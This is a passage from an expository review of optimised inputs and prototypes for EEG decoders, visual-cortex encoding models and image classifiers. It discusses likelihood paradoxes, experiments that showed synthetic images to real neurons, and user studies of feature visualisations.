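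However, the prototypes differed in voltage level, while this comparison of the recordings measured the size of slow fluctuations. The prototypes therefore helped locate a difference between the recordings but did not describe it correctly. The difference may not come from the brain, since the researchers suggest that patients may move their eyes less. As with the sex classifiers trained on single frequency bands, retraining does not show how much the original network relied on this activity.

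### The most likely recording is not a typical one

A class prototype is atypical in the same way as a flat MEG window. Each sample has 2,688 values, so samples from a class lie about 52 standard deviations from the class mean. The density at the mean is e^1344, or about 10^584, times that of a typical sample, but the region around it is so small that the model almost never generates anything like the prototype. Nalisnick and colleagues describe a model of clothing images in which an all-black image had the highest density of any they tested, though the model was never seen to generate one.

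This matters for EEG because classes often differ in the strength of a rhythm. A window of resting EEG can start at any point in the cycle, so write the rhythm as

a·cos(ωt) + b·sin(ωt)

where a and b are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The most common amplitude is σ, but the density of (a, b) is highest at (0, 0), where there is no rhythm. If σ is 1 in healthy people and 2 in patients, the patients' rhythm is typically twice as strong, and yet both prototypes are flat. Stronger slow waves in patients, a well-known sign of pathology, are a difference of this kind.

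EEG-InvNet learns a density with a single peak for each class. If every phase of a rhythm is equally likely, a perfectly trained model cannot have its only peak at one phase, so its prototype would not contain the rhythm. The alpha waves in the actual prototypes must therefore come from an imperfect fit or from the classification term, which pushes the class means apart. They may still show something the network uses, but their amplitude is not a reliable guide to what is typical of healthy people.

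Other generative models have similarly odd density peaks. In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) looked for images to which diffusion models assign unusually high densities. They found blank images, cartoon-like drawings or blurred pictures, depending on the noise level, although the training data contained no cartoons. A prototype EEG with very regular waves could be a similar simplification.

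One could instead start from a real healthy recording, add μ_pathological − μ_healthy to its z, and run the network backwards. If the two classes have the same covariance and the model fits well, the result is a typical pathological recording, and comparing it with the original shows what changed. Izmailov and colleagues similarly start from real images and change one internal activation at a time. Schirrmeister and Ball do not report such a test for EEG-InvNet.

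### Likelihood as a constraint

A high likelihood does not guarantee that an input resembles the training data. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained an invertible network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They measured likelihood in bits per value, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. New photographs from CIFAR-10 needed 3.46 bits, but pictures of house numbers needed only 2.39, and images of a single colour 0.59.

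House numbers also had a higher likelihood than the photographs in networks that, like EEG-InvNet, have a constant determinant. Nalisnick and colleagues gave an approximate explanation for these networks. If a model has learned a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, its average log density for other data with mean 0 and variance v is −v/2 plus a constant. Data that vary less than the training data therefore score higher. House numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as the photographs but vary less. For EEG, a likelihood constraint should prevent implausibly large voltages, but it may favour recordings whose voltages vary too little.

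The likelihood may also favour signals that are too smooth. In *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks through Hierarchies of Distributions*, Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues (2020) found that relations between neighbouring pixels largely determine an image's likelihood. Networks trained on different sets of colour images ranked images by likelihood almost identically, with correlations above 0.96. When they changed an image to maximise its likelihood, while fixing the part of z that determined the object, the fine detail disappeared and only the overall shape remained, much as if they had applied a smoothness penalty.

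Their solution was to subtract the log likelihood under a second network, trained on a much wider range of images, to cancel whatever all images have in common. On a scale where guessing gives 50%, this raised the score for detecting house numbers from 8.8% to 93.9%. EEG-InvNet's classification term also compares two likelihoods, but both are for EEG classes, so it does not measure whether a signal is EEG at all. Izmailov and colleagues trained an invertible classifier on images of clothing, and it put about 75% of handwritten digits in the class "sandal", often with a higher likelihood than real sandals. Researchers are still working on the problem, as in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026).

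Requiring a typical likelihood instead of a high one would exclude the prototypes. Typicality is also hard to test reliably for a single input, according to *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020), because it is difficult to define beyond simple distributions.

### Prototypes for a single electrode

An alpha wave at one electrode of a class prototype may matter only in combination with the other 20 signals. Schirrmeister and Ball therefore also optimised a signal v for one electrode at a time, filling in the other electrodes from real training windows. They estimated the density of v as

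p(v | c) ≈ (1/n) Σₗ p(xₗ with its signal at this electrode replaced by v | c)

and maximised both this density and the class probability that follows from it. The pathological prototypes had large slow waves at T3 and T4, over the temples, while some of the healthy ones had alpha waves, for example at C4 and T6. Both agree with what neurologists know about pathological EEG.

At several electrodes, no signal clearly indicated either class. *Understanding Pathology Decoding With Invertible Networks*, another chapter of the thesis, notes that this is expected if the network uses a feature such as synchrony between electrodes, which a single electrode's signal cannot contain. A single signal would also miss the scalp distribution that Jochmann and colleagues found important for sex classification.

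Random filling can also make an uninformative electrode look informative. In the two-channel example, suppose s averages +1 in healthy people and −1 in patients, with a variance of 1 within each class. Channel 2 contains only interference, so knowing its value should leave the probability of each class at 50%. When x₂ is −1, under the model, x₁ averages −1 for healthy people and −3 for patients. If x₁ is instead filled in from random recordings, its values centre on zero, which is closer to −1 than to −3, so the formula gives a probability of 64% for "healthy". At x₂ = −2 it gives 76%.

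The single-electrode prototypes can therefore bring back the suppressor problem that the class prototypes avoid in the linear case. Schirrmeister and Ball call their estimate a coarse approximation. Using only recordings that resemble v at the chosen electrode would reduce the error, but close matches to a two-second signal are rare.

### EEG-CosNet, a copy small enough to display

Schirrmeister and Ball also trained a much smaller network, EEG-CosNet, to reproduce the class probabilities of EEG-InvNet. It works in four steps:

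1. It combines the 21 electrodes linearly into 64 signals.
2. It slides a one-second waveform along each signal and computes the absolute cosine similarity at every position. This is 1 if the shapes match, even upside down, and 0 if they are unrelated.
3. It averages the similarities over time, which leaves 64 numbers.
4. It computes the probability of pathology from a weighted sum of these numbers.

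The waveforms that indicated a healthy recording were mostly regular alpha and beta waves. Those that indicated pathology were slower or more irregular.

EEG-CosNet's predictions matched EEG-InvNet's for 88.8% of the test recordings. Its accuracy was 82.6%, which is 2.9 percentage points lower than EEG-InvNet's. If the two networks made mistakes independently, they would agree on about 73% of recordings given their accuracies. The higher observed agreement implies that EEG-CosNet also reproduced roughly seven in ten of EEG-InvNet's mistakes.

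The agreement shows that 64 waveforms are enough to predict most of EEG-InvNet's decisions, but not that EEG-InvNet uses the same waveforms. Some recordings may be mislabelled or difficult for any classifier, so even two unrelated networks could share mistakes. Comparing EEG-InvNet with a small network trained directly on the labels would have shown how much of the agreement comes from imitation, but the paper does not report this comparison.

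Because cosine similarity ignores the overall strength of the signal, EEG-CosNet can detect that slow waves dominate a recording but not that the whole recording is unusually strong. EEG-InvNet can also use overall strength, which may explain some of the disagreements between the two networks.

Schirrmeister and Ball converted the electrode weights and the final weights from filters into patterns, so even this small network is not shown exactly as it works.

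## Visual cortex: optimised images shown to real brains

An optimised EEG signal is hard to test because no brain produced it and experimenters cannot easily make one do so. Vision research offers a better test because it uses encoding models, which, unlike decoders, take in an image and predict the brain's response. Researchers can search for the image with the highest predicted response, show it to an animal or a person, and record the actual response.

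### Fitting a model and finding the image

Walker, Sinz and colleagues (2019), in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*, did this in the primary visual cortex (V1) of five mice. On the first day, each mouse saw 5,100 photographs while a microscope recorded the activity of more than 2,000 neurons. Overnight, the researchers trained a convolutional network to predict the responses. Its layers turn an image x into a set of features φ(x) that all neurons share, and each neuron i has its own weights for combining them:

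r̂ᵢ = g(wᵢ·φ(x) + bᵢ)

The function g keeps the predicted response r̂ᵢ positive. Training minimises r̂ − r log r̂, averaged over neurons, where r is the recorded response. The derivative with respect to r̂, 1 − r/r̂, is zero only when the prediction equals the recording. Other parts of the network corrected for eye movements, running and pupil size. On new photographs, the model reached 77.8% of the accuracy that the neurons' variability allowed.

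To find the best image for a neuron, the researchers started from random noise and followed the gradient of the predicted response, averaged over four networks with different random starting weights. They blurred the image after every step and weakened the high frequencies in the gradient. They then gave all images the same brightness and contrast, so that stronger contrast alone could not raise the predicted response.

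They also fitted a linear version of the model and ran the same search on it. This gave each neuron's linear receptive field, a smoothed copy of the model's weights for that neuron. In a decoder, such a filter can mislead because some of its weights only cancel interference. An encoding model's input has no interference to cancel, since the experimenter chooses every pixel. If a neuron were linear and the fit were accurate, its filter would be the image that excites it most at a given contrast.

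### How the mouse neurons responded

Over the following days, Walker and colleagues showed the images to the same neurons and compared the responses with those to four kinds of control image:

| Control image | Neurons tested | Fired more to optimised image | Significantly more | Significantly less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear receptive field | 750 | 569 | 228 | 10 |
| Best Gabor patch | 150 | 131 | 93 | 2 |
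| Best photograph, cropped | 150 | 114 | 52 | 11 |
| Same photograph, whole | 150 | 102 | 62 | 11 |

The optimised images contained corners, checkerboards and curved strokes. Nearly all the neurons fired more to these images than to Gabor patches, the stripes with faded edges that textbooks describe as the preferred stimulus of V1 neurons.

Photographs did better against the optimised images. For each neuron, the researchers used the model to pick the best of 5,000 new photographs, which they cropped to the size and position of the optimised image. If the two kinds of image were equally effective, about 4 of 150 neurons would by chance fire significantly less to the optimised image. In fact 11 did, so the search probably missed a better image for some neurons.

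The choice of neurons also favoured the optimised images. Walker and colleagues selected neurons that responded reliably and that both models predicted well, then prioritised those for which the nonlinear model had the largest advantage. The figure of 569 out of 750 therefore does not describe V1 neurons in general. Newer studies also select neurons. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) kept only neurons whose predicted and recorded responses correlated above 0.4, which was 84% of those recorded in monkey V1 but only 52% in V4, a later visual area.

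### Monkey V4 and the cost of extrapolation

Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo published a similar experiment on V4 in 2019. According to MIT News' *Putting vision models to the test*, they took a network trained to recognise objects in more than a million photographs and matched its units to 5 to 40 recorded neurons at a time. The neurons responded about 40% more to the synthetic images than to natural ones. In a harder test, they tried to excite one neuron while keeping its neighbours quiet, and for most neurons they succeeded with little increase in the neighbours' activity.

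Wiserpub's *Such tailored regulation of neural activity could lead to new types of neuroscience experiments* reports that the study used three macaques and that synthetic images raised responses 39% above the highest response to any real-world image. The synthetic images caused more firing than every natural image at 40 of the 59 recording sites, so by this strict standard the method failed at about a third of them.

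MIT News reports that the model's predictions were about 54% accurate for the synthetic images and nearly 90% accurate for natural ones. This gap directly measures how much worse the model performs outside the range of its training data. A comparable figure for an EEG decoder would require knowing the correct output for an optimised signal.

### Why the predictions are too high

Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, studied the inferior temporal cortex (IT) of three macaques, the last stage of the brain's main pathway for recognising objects. Instead of creating an image from scratch, they looked for a small change δ to a photograph x. If f(x) is the list of predicted responses at about ten recording sites, the predicted effect of the change is

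Δ = f(x + δ) − f(x)

They maximised Δ·û, where the output direction û specifies which sites should respond more, and penalised side effects (the part of Δ at right angles to û) beyond a small allowance. The image changes were nearly invisible, but they shifted the recorded responses by an average of 2.7 standard deviations of the usual variation between photographs, with side effects about 40% as large. In three examples, the target sites averaged 514, 252 and 152 spikes per second, while their highest responses to unchanged photographs were 294, 223 and 164.

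The model largely predicted the directions in which the responses would be easiest to move, but it overestimated how far they would move. We should expect this overestimation from any search that uses an imperfect model, because the search favours images whose responses the model overestimates. Suppose the true responses to 1,000 images vary around 10 with a standard deviation of 2, and the model's errors are independent of them and have the same standard deviation. The image with the highest prediction will typically have a predicted response of about 19 and a true response of about 15, while the best image would reach about 16.5. A search over pixels can choose from many more images, so it has more chances to find ones whose responses the model overestimates.

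Gaziv and colleagues also ran a simulation in which units from the network itself replaced the monkey's neurons. Even when they fitted the model with as many images as ImageNet contains, the ratio of intended effects to side effects was five times lower than predicted. Fitting errors alone can therefore cause a large shortfall, although differences between the network and a real brain probably add to it.

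The nearly invisible changes resemble adversarial examples, but real neurons responded to them. An optimised pattern that looks meaningless to us may therefore drive real neurons as well as the network.

### Evolving images without an encoding model

Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons*, avoided the errors of an encoding model by letting the recorded neuron guide the search:

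1. Start with 40 random textures, each represented by a code of 4,096 numbers that a generator turns into an image.
2. Show each image to the monkey for a tenth of a second and count the neuron's spikes.
3. Keep the ten codes with the highest counts, and create 30 new ones by recombining and randomly changing the more successful codes.
4. Repeat for up to 250 generations, which takes one to three hours.

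The generator acts as a fairly loose image prior, since it can also produce shapes that match no object (*Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity and gaze behavior*, 2021).

In 45 of 46 experiments on IT in six monkeys, responses to the synthetic images rose significantly over the generations. The average increase was between 25 and 84 spikes per second, depending on the monkey, while responses to a fixed set of comparison images changed little. The researchers then compared the highest response to any synthetic image with the highest response to any comparison image. The synthetic image produced a significantly higher response in 24 experiments, and the comparison image did in one. The difference was not significant in the other 21.

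One site responded slightly more to photographs of an animal-care worker in a mask and gown than to its evolved images, which somewhat resembled that person.

A neuron's firing varies from one presentation to the next, so a search like this also keeps some images that scored high by chance. To check for this in one neuron, Ponce and colleagues showed its evolved images again two days later, along with 2,550 natural images, repeating each 10 to 12 times. Images from late generations still produced the strongest responses. The researchers also tested the method in V1, where gratings can independently reveal a neuron's preferred orientation. The orientations in the evolved images had an average correlation of 0.59 with those preferences, compared with 0.01 after shuffling.

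Ponce and colleagues report that their evolved images excited neurons more than images optimised with convolutional models of those neurons. This fits the idea that model errors limit how well model-optimised images work. But evolving images requires hours of recording for each neuron, whereas an encoding model can produce images for hundreds of neurons overnight.

### From neurons to human brain regions

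Functional MRI (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels. In Shinkle and Lescroart (2025), *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, each voxel in the new scans covered about 27 cubic millimetres, so its response combined the activity of a great many neurons.

Their encoding model used Inception V3, a network trained to classify photographs. They ran two hours of film clips through it, collected about 78,000 features from 21 layers, and used ridge regression to predict each voxel's response from these features. The regression weights act as an extra layer of the network, so the gradient of a predicted response can pass all the way back to the pixels. To create an image for a whole region, they maximised a scaled version of

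s = (z − z̄)·φ(x)

Here φ(x) is the list of features, z is the region's standardised weights and z̄ is the average of those weights over five regions. Subtracting the average removes what all five regions share, much as subtracting one logit from another does in a classifier.

They then showed the images to people in a scanner. In each of two participants, four of the five regions responded more strongly to images designed for them than to images designed for the other regions. The difference was significant for the face region, the body region and one scene region in the first participant, but only for the face region in the second. In another experiment, they made images from four people's data and showed them to four other people. V3 (an early visual area), the face region and the body region each responded significantly more strongly to their own images than to the others. The difference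 was not significant in the scene region, and the object region did not respond most strongly to its own images.

These comparisons were between different optimised images. They show that the images were selective for several regions, but not that an optimised face excites the face region more than a photograph of a face would.

Researchers have yet to test many newer images in this way. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) checks a model against what brain regions are already known to respond to. The search produced facial features for the face region from all five random starts, and frozen streaks of movement for a motion region. This agreement is reassuring, but it cannot confirm an unexpected feature in a less familiar region.

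In *NEvo*, Tang, Salehi and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to two-second videos. They evolved text prompts for image and video generators and scored the results with an encoding model. They first searched for the best still image, then for the best way to animate it. Compared with showing the first frame as a still, the motion raised the predicted response by 0.61 units in a motion region and 0.14 in the face region. A gradient-based method failed to produce meaningful videos, and the predicted responses to its videos averaged only 24% of those to natural videos.

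Tang and colleagues used the same model to guide the search and to score its results, so the predicted responses are probably too high. *NeuroVolve* (2025) uses one encoding model to optimise images and a separate one to validate them. This should expose some of the first model's errors, but the two models could share others, since both predict responses recorded in scans of the same people.

### What a successful image leaves open

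If a neuron fires as strongly to an optimised image as the model predicted, the model has extrapolated correctly to an image unlike its training data, so the predicted response cannot be an artefact of the network alone. The image may still not describe what the neuron does in natural vision.

The image that excites a neuron most can be a poor guide to its responses to ordinary scenes. Walker and colleagues used each neuron's optimised image as a linear filter to predict the neuron's responses to 100 photographs, and did the same with its linear receptive field. The receptive field predicted the responses better, although most neurons fired less to it than to the optimised image.

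According to the model, only 1.6% of photographs would excite a neuron more than half as much as its optimised image, and only 0.04% would excite it at least three quarters as much. But the few photographs that came closest to producing the same response looked very similar to the optimised images, so the features do occur in nature. Ponce and colleagues likewise found that the photographs most similar to a neuron's evolved image, as measured by the features of an image classifier, excited it more than other photographs did.

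A single image can leave out much of what a neuron responds to. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds across the visual hierarchy* (2026) reports that most neurons in visual cortex respond strongly to images with little or no connection in meaning. One neuron, for example, might respond to a centipede, a truck and a bridge. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026) tests which changes a neuron tolerates by synthesising images with a predictive model and showing them to mice. Ponce and colleagues doubt that a neuron must have a single best image.

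*Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* (2025) also searches for the images that activate V4 neurons least, because the most activating image does not show what makes a neuron fire less. It finds that these images, like the most activating ones, contain structured combinations of features.

Even a correct, recognisable image can suggest the wrong explanation. Khosla and Wehbe (2026), in *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity and functional specialization*, trained networks from scratch to predict fMRI responses in four regions. Units in the face-region network became face detectors without any category labels. The networks mostly kept such preferences even when trained without any images of the preferred category. Khosla and Wehbe conclude that these regions respond to general visual patterns typical of their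 preferred category. If so, an optimised face correctly predicts what excites the face region, but it does not show that the region has a mechanism specific to faces.

### Why a decoder is harder to test

With an encoding model, the experimenter controls the input, and the brain's response is the correct output. A decoder takes brain activity as input, and its correct output is what the person did, saw or heard. To test an optimised MEG window for "left hand" in the same way, researchers would have to make a brain produce that window and then check whether the person moved their left hand. Running the window through the decoder again would only reproduce the score the search had already maximised.

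Gaziv and colleagues note that direct stimulation of the brain, with electricity or light, is invasive and still crude. Their results suggest a more basic obstacle, which is that the responses of some recording sites are correlated, so it is hard to change one without affecting the others. When they allowed their model no effect on the other sites, it could not find a change to the image that worked. An optimised MEG window sets 7,650 values, one for each sensor at each time point, and there may be no brain that can produce that combination.

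One way around this is to search over stimuli instead of signals. If g(x) is the brain activity that an image x evokes and f is the decoder, the search maximises

u·f(g(x))

When g is a real brain, every input to the decoder is a real recording. *MindPilot* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of loop to adjust images until features decoded from the EEG resemble a target. In most of its experiments, a network that predicts EEG from images replaced the brain. The best network's predictions had an average correlation of 0.34 with real EEG, and noise in the recordings limited the achievable correlation to roughly 0.39.

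The researchers also ran the loop with ten people, who memorised a target image and then viewed generated images while their EEG guided the search. Over the rounds, participants rated the images as increasingly similar to the target. These ratings correlated with similarity scores computed from the EEG, but the researchers excluded four of the ten people from this analysis because of poor recordings, without documenting a numerical threshold. In a separate task, average pleasantness ratings rose from 0.45 to 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the ratings themselves guided that search, so the result is not evidence about EEG.

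An encoding model can also replace the scanner when the decoder works on fMRI. *StimFlow* (2026) generates synthetic fMRI from photographs and passes it to MindEye2, a decoder that reconstructs what a person saw. The reconstructions showed the right objects, poses and layouts, although those from real fMRI were better. A search through such a model would keep the decoder's input closer to real brain activity, but it could exploit errors in both networks.

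Searching over images can find the decoder's preferred input only among the signals that images evoke. Li, Xie and colleagues also note that different images can evoke similar EEG, so the final image may not be the only one that produces the desired output. For a decoder of typing or sleep stages, the relevant activity does not come from looking at a picture, and experimenters may have no stimulus they can adjust to produce it.

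## Experiments with people: whether optimised images help predict a network

Several groups have tested whether optimised images help people understand what a unit in a network responds to. Someone who understands a unit should be able to predict which of two new photographs activates it more. Optimised images helped people make these predictions, but photographs that strongly activated the unit helped at least as much.

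### Picking the more activating photograph

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested how well people understood Inception V1, an ImageNet classifier also known as GoogLeNet. Each unit they tested was one channel of a layer, with its activation averaged over the whole image. In the main version of the task, participants saw nine reference images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it as little as possible. Alongside these were two new photographs, one from each end of the unit's range, and participants had to pick the one that activated the unit more. The reference images were either photographs or optimised images, and some trials had no reference images.

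Ten people familiar with such networks judged 45 units. They chose correctly in 82% of trials with optimised images and 92% with photographs, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Without reference images, they did little better than guessing. With photographs, they were also more confident and gave correct answers almost four seconds faster.

A second experiment with 23 people and 80 units gave the same ranking, and laypeople did about as well as experts. Photographs still led to higher accuracy than optimised images when participants saw fewer references. With just one strongly activating image, accuracy was 64% for an optimised image and 73% for a photograph.

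That last comparison helps address the criticism in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) that the weakly activating images can give the answer away. If they show corn and so does one of the two new photographs, a participant can rule that photograph out without knowing what the unit detects. The paper describes a control experiment that replaces the strongly activating images with uninformative ones. Participants should then score 50% if the task measures only how well they understand the feature. The criticism casts doubt on the high scores, but it cannot explain why participants also did better with photographs than with optimised images when they saw no weakly activating images.

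The optimised images activated the units about ten times as strongly as the photographs did. To test whether this difference was the problem, Borowski and colleagues stopped optimising some images once they activated the units as strongly as the photographs did. The resulting images had little contrast and hardly resembled anything meaningful.

### Predicting the effect of covering part of an image

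A participant can choose the correct photograph while misunderstanding what the unit responds to. If a unit responds to branches, and the photographs that activate it often show birds on branches, someone who thinks it detects birds will still tend to choose correctly. The task therefore does not test the claim that optimisation isolates the cause of a unit's response.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested whether optimised images help people predict how hiding part of a photograph changes a unit's activation. They took a photograph that strongly activated the unit and made two copies, each with a 90-by-90-pixel patch hiding a different part. They placed one patch where it lowered the activation most and the other where it lowered it least. Participants had to choose the copy with the higher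 activation. For example, someone who knows that the unit responds to branches should choose the copy in which the branch is still visible.

The researchers recruited 323 crowdworkers, and the main comparison includes 50 people for each kind of reference image. The table shows the results next to those of the earlier task:

| Reference images | Choosing between photographs | Choosing between covered copies |
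|---|---|---|
| Optimised | 82% | 68% |
| Photographs | 92% | 66–67% |
| None | About 50% | 60% |

People probably reached 60% without references by assuming that the main object matters most. A simple rule of keeping the most prominent object visible scored 63%. Optimised images added only a little, about as much as photographs did. The margins of error allow a difference of about five percentage points in either direction, so the study does not show that the two are equally good, but it does not support the claim that optimised images are much better at revealing causes. Lack of effort probably does not explain these results, since two of the researchers did the task and scored only one to six points higher than the crowdworkers.

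The patches also had a fixed size and shape, which Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge limits the precision of the test. A large patch may cover both a dog's eye and much of its face, so the task may not separate an eye detector from a face detector. Optimised images should be most useful for this kind of distinction.

Many researchers look at optimised images and photographs together, hoping that the photographs make the feature easy to recognise and the optimised images show which part of it matters. One group in the study saw five photographs and four optimised images, and did no better than the groups that saw only photographs or only optimised images. But it saw fewer photographs than the photograph group, so the study does not show whether adding optimised images to a full set of photographs helps.

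### Larger networks and less extreme photographs

Newer networks classify images much more accurately than Inception V1, and their units might also be easier to understand. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the first task on 767 units from nine networks, with more than 1,900 participants. The networks had between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters, and some had trained on 400 million images instead of about one million.

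None of the networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. With photographs as references, people scored about 80% on all nine, and most differences between networks were not significant. Optimised images helped less than photographs for every network tested with both. They helped more for a network trained to resist small changes to its input than for an ordinary network of the same design. This fits the clearer images that Engstrom and colleagues obtained from such networks, but photographs still helped far more than optimised images for the resistant network.

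The comparison of optimised images may be unfair to newer networks, because researchers developed the search mainly on GoogLeNet. Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted the number of steps and the variety of the images for each network, but left other settings unchanged. The scores with photographs do not depend on the search, and they did not improve with size either.

All the scores so far come from photographs at the two extremes of a unit's range. This should suit optimised images, which show an extreme, but most photographs a network processes activate any given unit only moderately. For two of the networks, the researchers therefore chose less extreme photographs, at the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. Although these still activate the unit more strongly than 99% of photographs do, accuracy with optimised images fell almost to chance. It also dropped sharply when the references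 were photographs. The activations tapered off smoothly towards the top, so there was no sign that the most extreme photographs triggered a separate kind of response.

A system that describes units in words shows a similar gap. In *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes labels for a unit, and an image generator illustrates each label so that the researchers can measure how strongly the unit responds. Images generated from the final labels activated their units more than reference images did about 95% of the time. But across a whole dataset, the correlation between how well an image fitted the label and how strongly it activated the unit averaged only about 0.05. Another network judged the fit, which may explain some of the weak correlation, but the three other labelling methods tested had even lower averages.

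### Comparing activations layer by layer

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested optimised images without asking people to interpret them. They made an optimised image for each class of Inception V1, ran it through the network, and compared its activations in every layer with those of real photographs. Let r(opt) be the rank correlation between the optimised image for a class and real photographs of that class. Let r(same) be the correlation between photographs of the same class, and r(diff) between photographs of different classes. The score for a layer is then

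(r(opt) − r(diff)) / (r(same) − r(diff))

The score is 1 if the optimised cat resembles real cats as much as they resemble each other, and 0 if it resembles them no more than an airplane does. The score was close to 0 for the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that optimised images do not explain how the network processes natural ones.

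That conclusion goes somewhat further than the evidence. Photographs of a class often share backgrounds and colours, which influence many units. An optimised image without an ordinary background could score low even if it contained the features the classification depends on. The researchers accept differences in simple features but argue that the layers that respond to parts of objects should still match, and the low scores in those layers are harder to attribute to backgrounds and colours.

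A high score would not prove that an optimised image is reliable, and Geirhos and colleagues present the test only as a minimum requirement. The method of Görgün and colleagues would probably pass almost by design, because it adjusts an image until its activations in several layers match those of reference photographs. Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its optimised images mislead while it still classifies photographs almost as before.

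### What a maximum leaves undetermined

Geirhos and colleagues then asked whether a better search could make optimised images fully reliable. In their setting, an input x has d values between 0 and 1, and the output f(x) also lies between 0 and 1. An observer learns which inputs give the highest and lowest outputs, along with those two output values, and then has to predict f(x) for other inputs.

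An observer who always guesses halfway between the highest and lowest output is never wrong by more than half the range. The theorems show that no rule can guarantee a smaller error if the observer knows only that f is a neural network, or only that it is a neural network fitted to data. For any such network, there is another with the same highest and lowest points for which the prediction is off by at least half the range at some input. The observer also cannot be sure whether a given output is closer to the highest value or the lowest.

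Surprisingly, the same is true of linear functions with two or more inputs. Take the weights from the two-channel decoder, 1 and −2, and rescale the output to lie between 0 and 1. Then compare it with a decoder that has weights 2 and −1:

f(x) = (x₁ − 2x₂ + 2)/3

g(x) = (2x₁ − x₂ + 1)/3

Both f and g have a maximum of 1 at (1, 0) and a minimum of 0 at (0, 1), but they differ at (1, 1), where f is 1/3 and g is 2/3. When each channel has its own limit, the optimised input shows only the signs of the weights.

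For linear decoders, this result depends on how the input is limited. If the input must stay within an L2 ball, the optimised input and the highest and lowest outputs together determine the decoder completely. But a deep network can behave in many different ways away from its maximum, whatever the limit. Geirhos and colleagues find that a weaker guarantee is possible if the observer knows that the output changes slowly enough with the input.

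The theorems are about guarantees for every possible input. They don't rule out useful predictions about how typical trained networks respond to photographs, and the 82% in the first experiment shows that people can sometimes make them. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using optimised images to form hypotheses rather than to confirm them, and always looking at real examples too.

### Inputs that a network treats as equal

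A search can return meaningless patterns even if it does not maximise anything. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) started from noise and adjusted it until its activations in one layer matched those for a natural image or sound. All later layers then match too, so the network gives the same answer for the result, called a model metamer, as for the original. Angrick and colleagues used a similar search, but to match a speech spectrum rather than an entire layer.

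About 20 people took part in each experiment. They sorted images into 16 categories, or identified the word in the middle of a two-second sound from a list of 793. Metamers for early layers were easy to recognise because they closely resembled the originals. For the last layers of ten image networks, people did little better than chance, and many of the images looked like noise. People were also markedly worse at recognising metamers for the late layers of two speech networks. The networks still put the metamers in the same classes as the originals.

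A search that drives an output far beyond its natural range cannot fully explain why optimised inputs are unrecognisable, because the metamers' activations matched those of natural images and sounds. Similarly, the car-engine signals of Schlegel and colleagues produced ordinary activations but had values far outside the training data. Normal activations are therefore not enough to show that an optimised input is itself normal.

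Adding a smoothness penalty made the image metamers easier to recognise, and training the network to resist small changes helped more. The metamers for late layers were still less recognisable than natural images in both cases.

Feather and colleagues also showed each network's metamers to other networks. Metamers that the other networks recognised better were also easier for people to recognise, for both images and sounds. The researchers concluded that much of what a network ignores is specific to that network. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports this, since metamers that matched the late layers of several networks at once could look natural and recognisable.

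The search method matters as well. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) used a gradient-free search to look for images that leave a network's response unchanged. For late layers of standard networks, other networks recognised these images far more often than they did ordinary metamers.

### User studies from 2025 and 2026

Newer methods can produce more helpful images. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports a study in which 174 people predicted which of two images would activate an output unit more strongly. They did better with images made by MACO, which fixes the spectrum, than with those made by the older Fourier method. One group saw no reference images, but no group saw photographs, so the study does not show whether MACO would overturn the earlier ranking.

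*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) measures resemblance rather than prediction. It optimises a text prompt so that a diffusion model generates images that activate a classifier. In its user study, 100 people compared the images with maps of the areas that the classifier focuses on. They more often saw a similarity in meaning or context with DEXTER's images, and in colour, shape or texture with those of an earlier method, DiffExplainer. An image can resemble the highlighted area without helping people predict what the classifier will do with a new photograph.

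Such studies are also slow and expensive. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), 21 people tried to work out what just two units detect from five highly activating photographs of each. The experiment took each person 25 minutes on average. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated in 2023 that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000.

### What carries over to EEG and MEG

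None of these experiments used brain recordings. Photographs may have helped people more than optimised images did because people are good at seeing what several photographs have in common. A viewer may see no common feature in nine real EEG windows, even if the decoder responds strongly to all of them, and real examples could then lose most of their advantage. An optimised signal with one clear rhythm might be easier to read, but that would not make it a better guide to the decoder's behaviour.

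The choice task can still be used, because participants don't have to name what they see. They could look at windows with a high value of u·f(x) and then choose which of two new recordings has the higher value. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) defines a unit as any function that turns a network's input into a single number, so an output direction counts as a unit.

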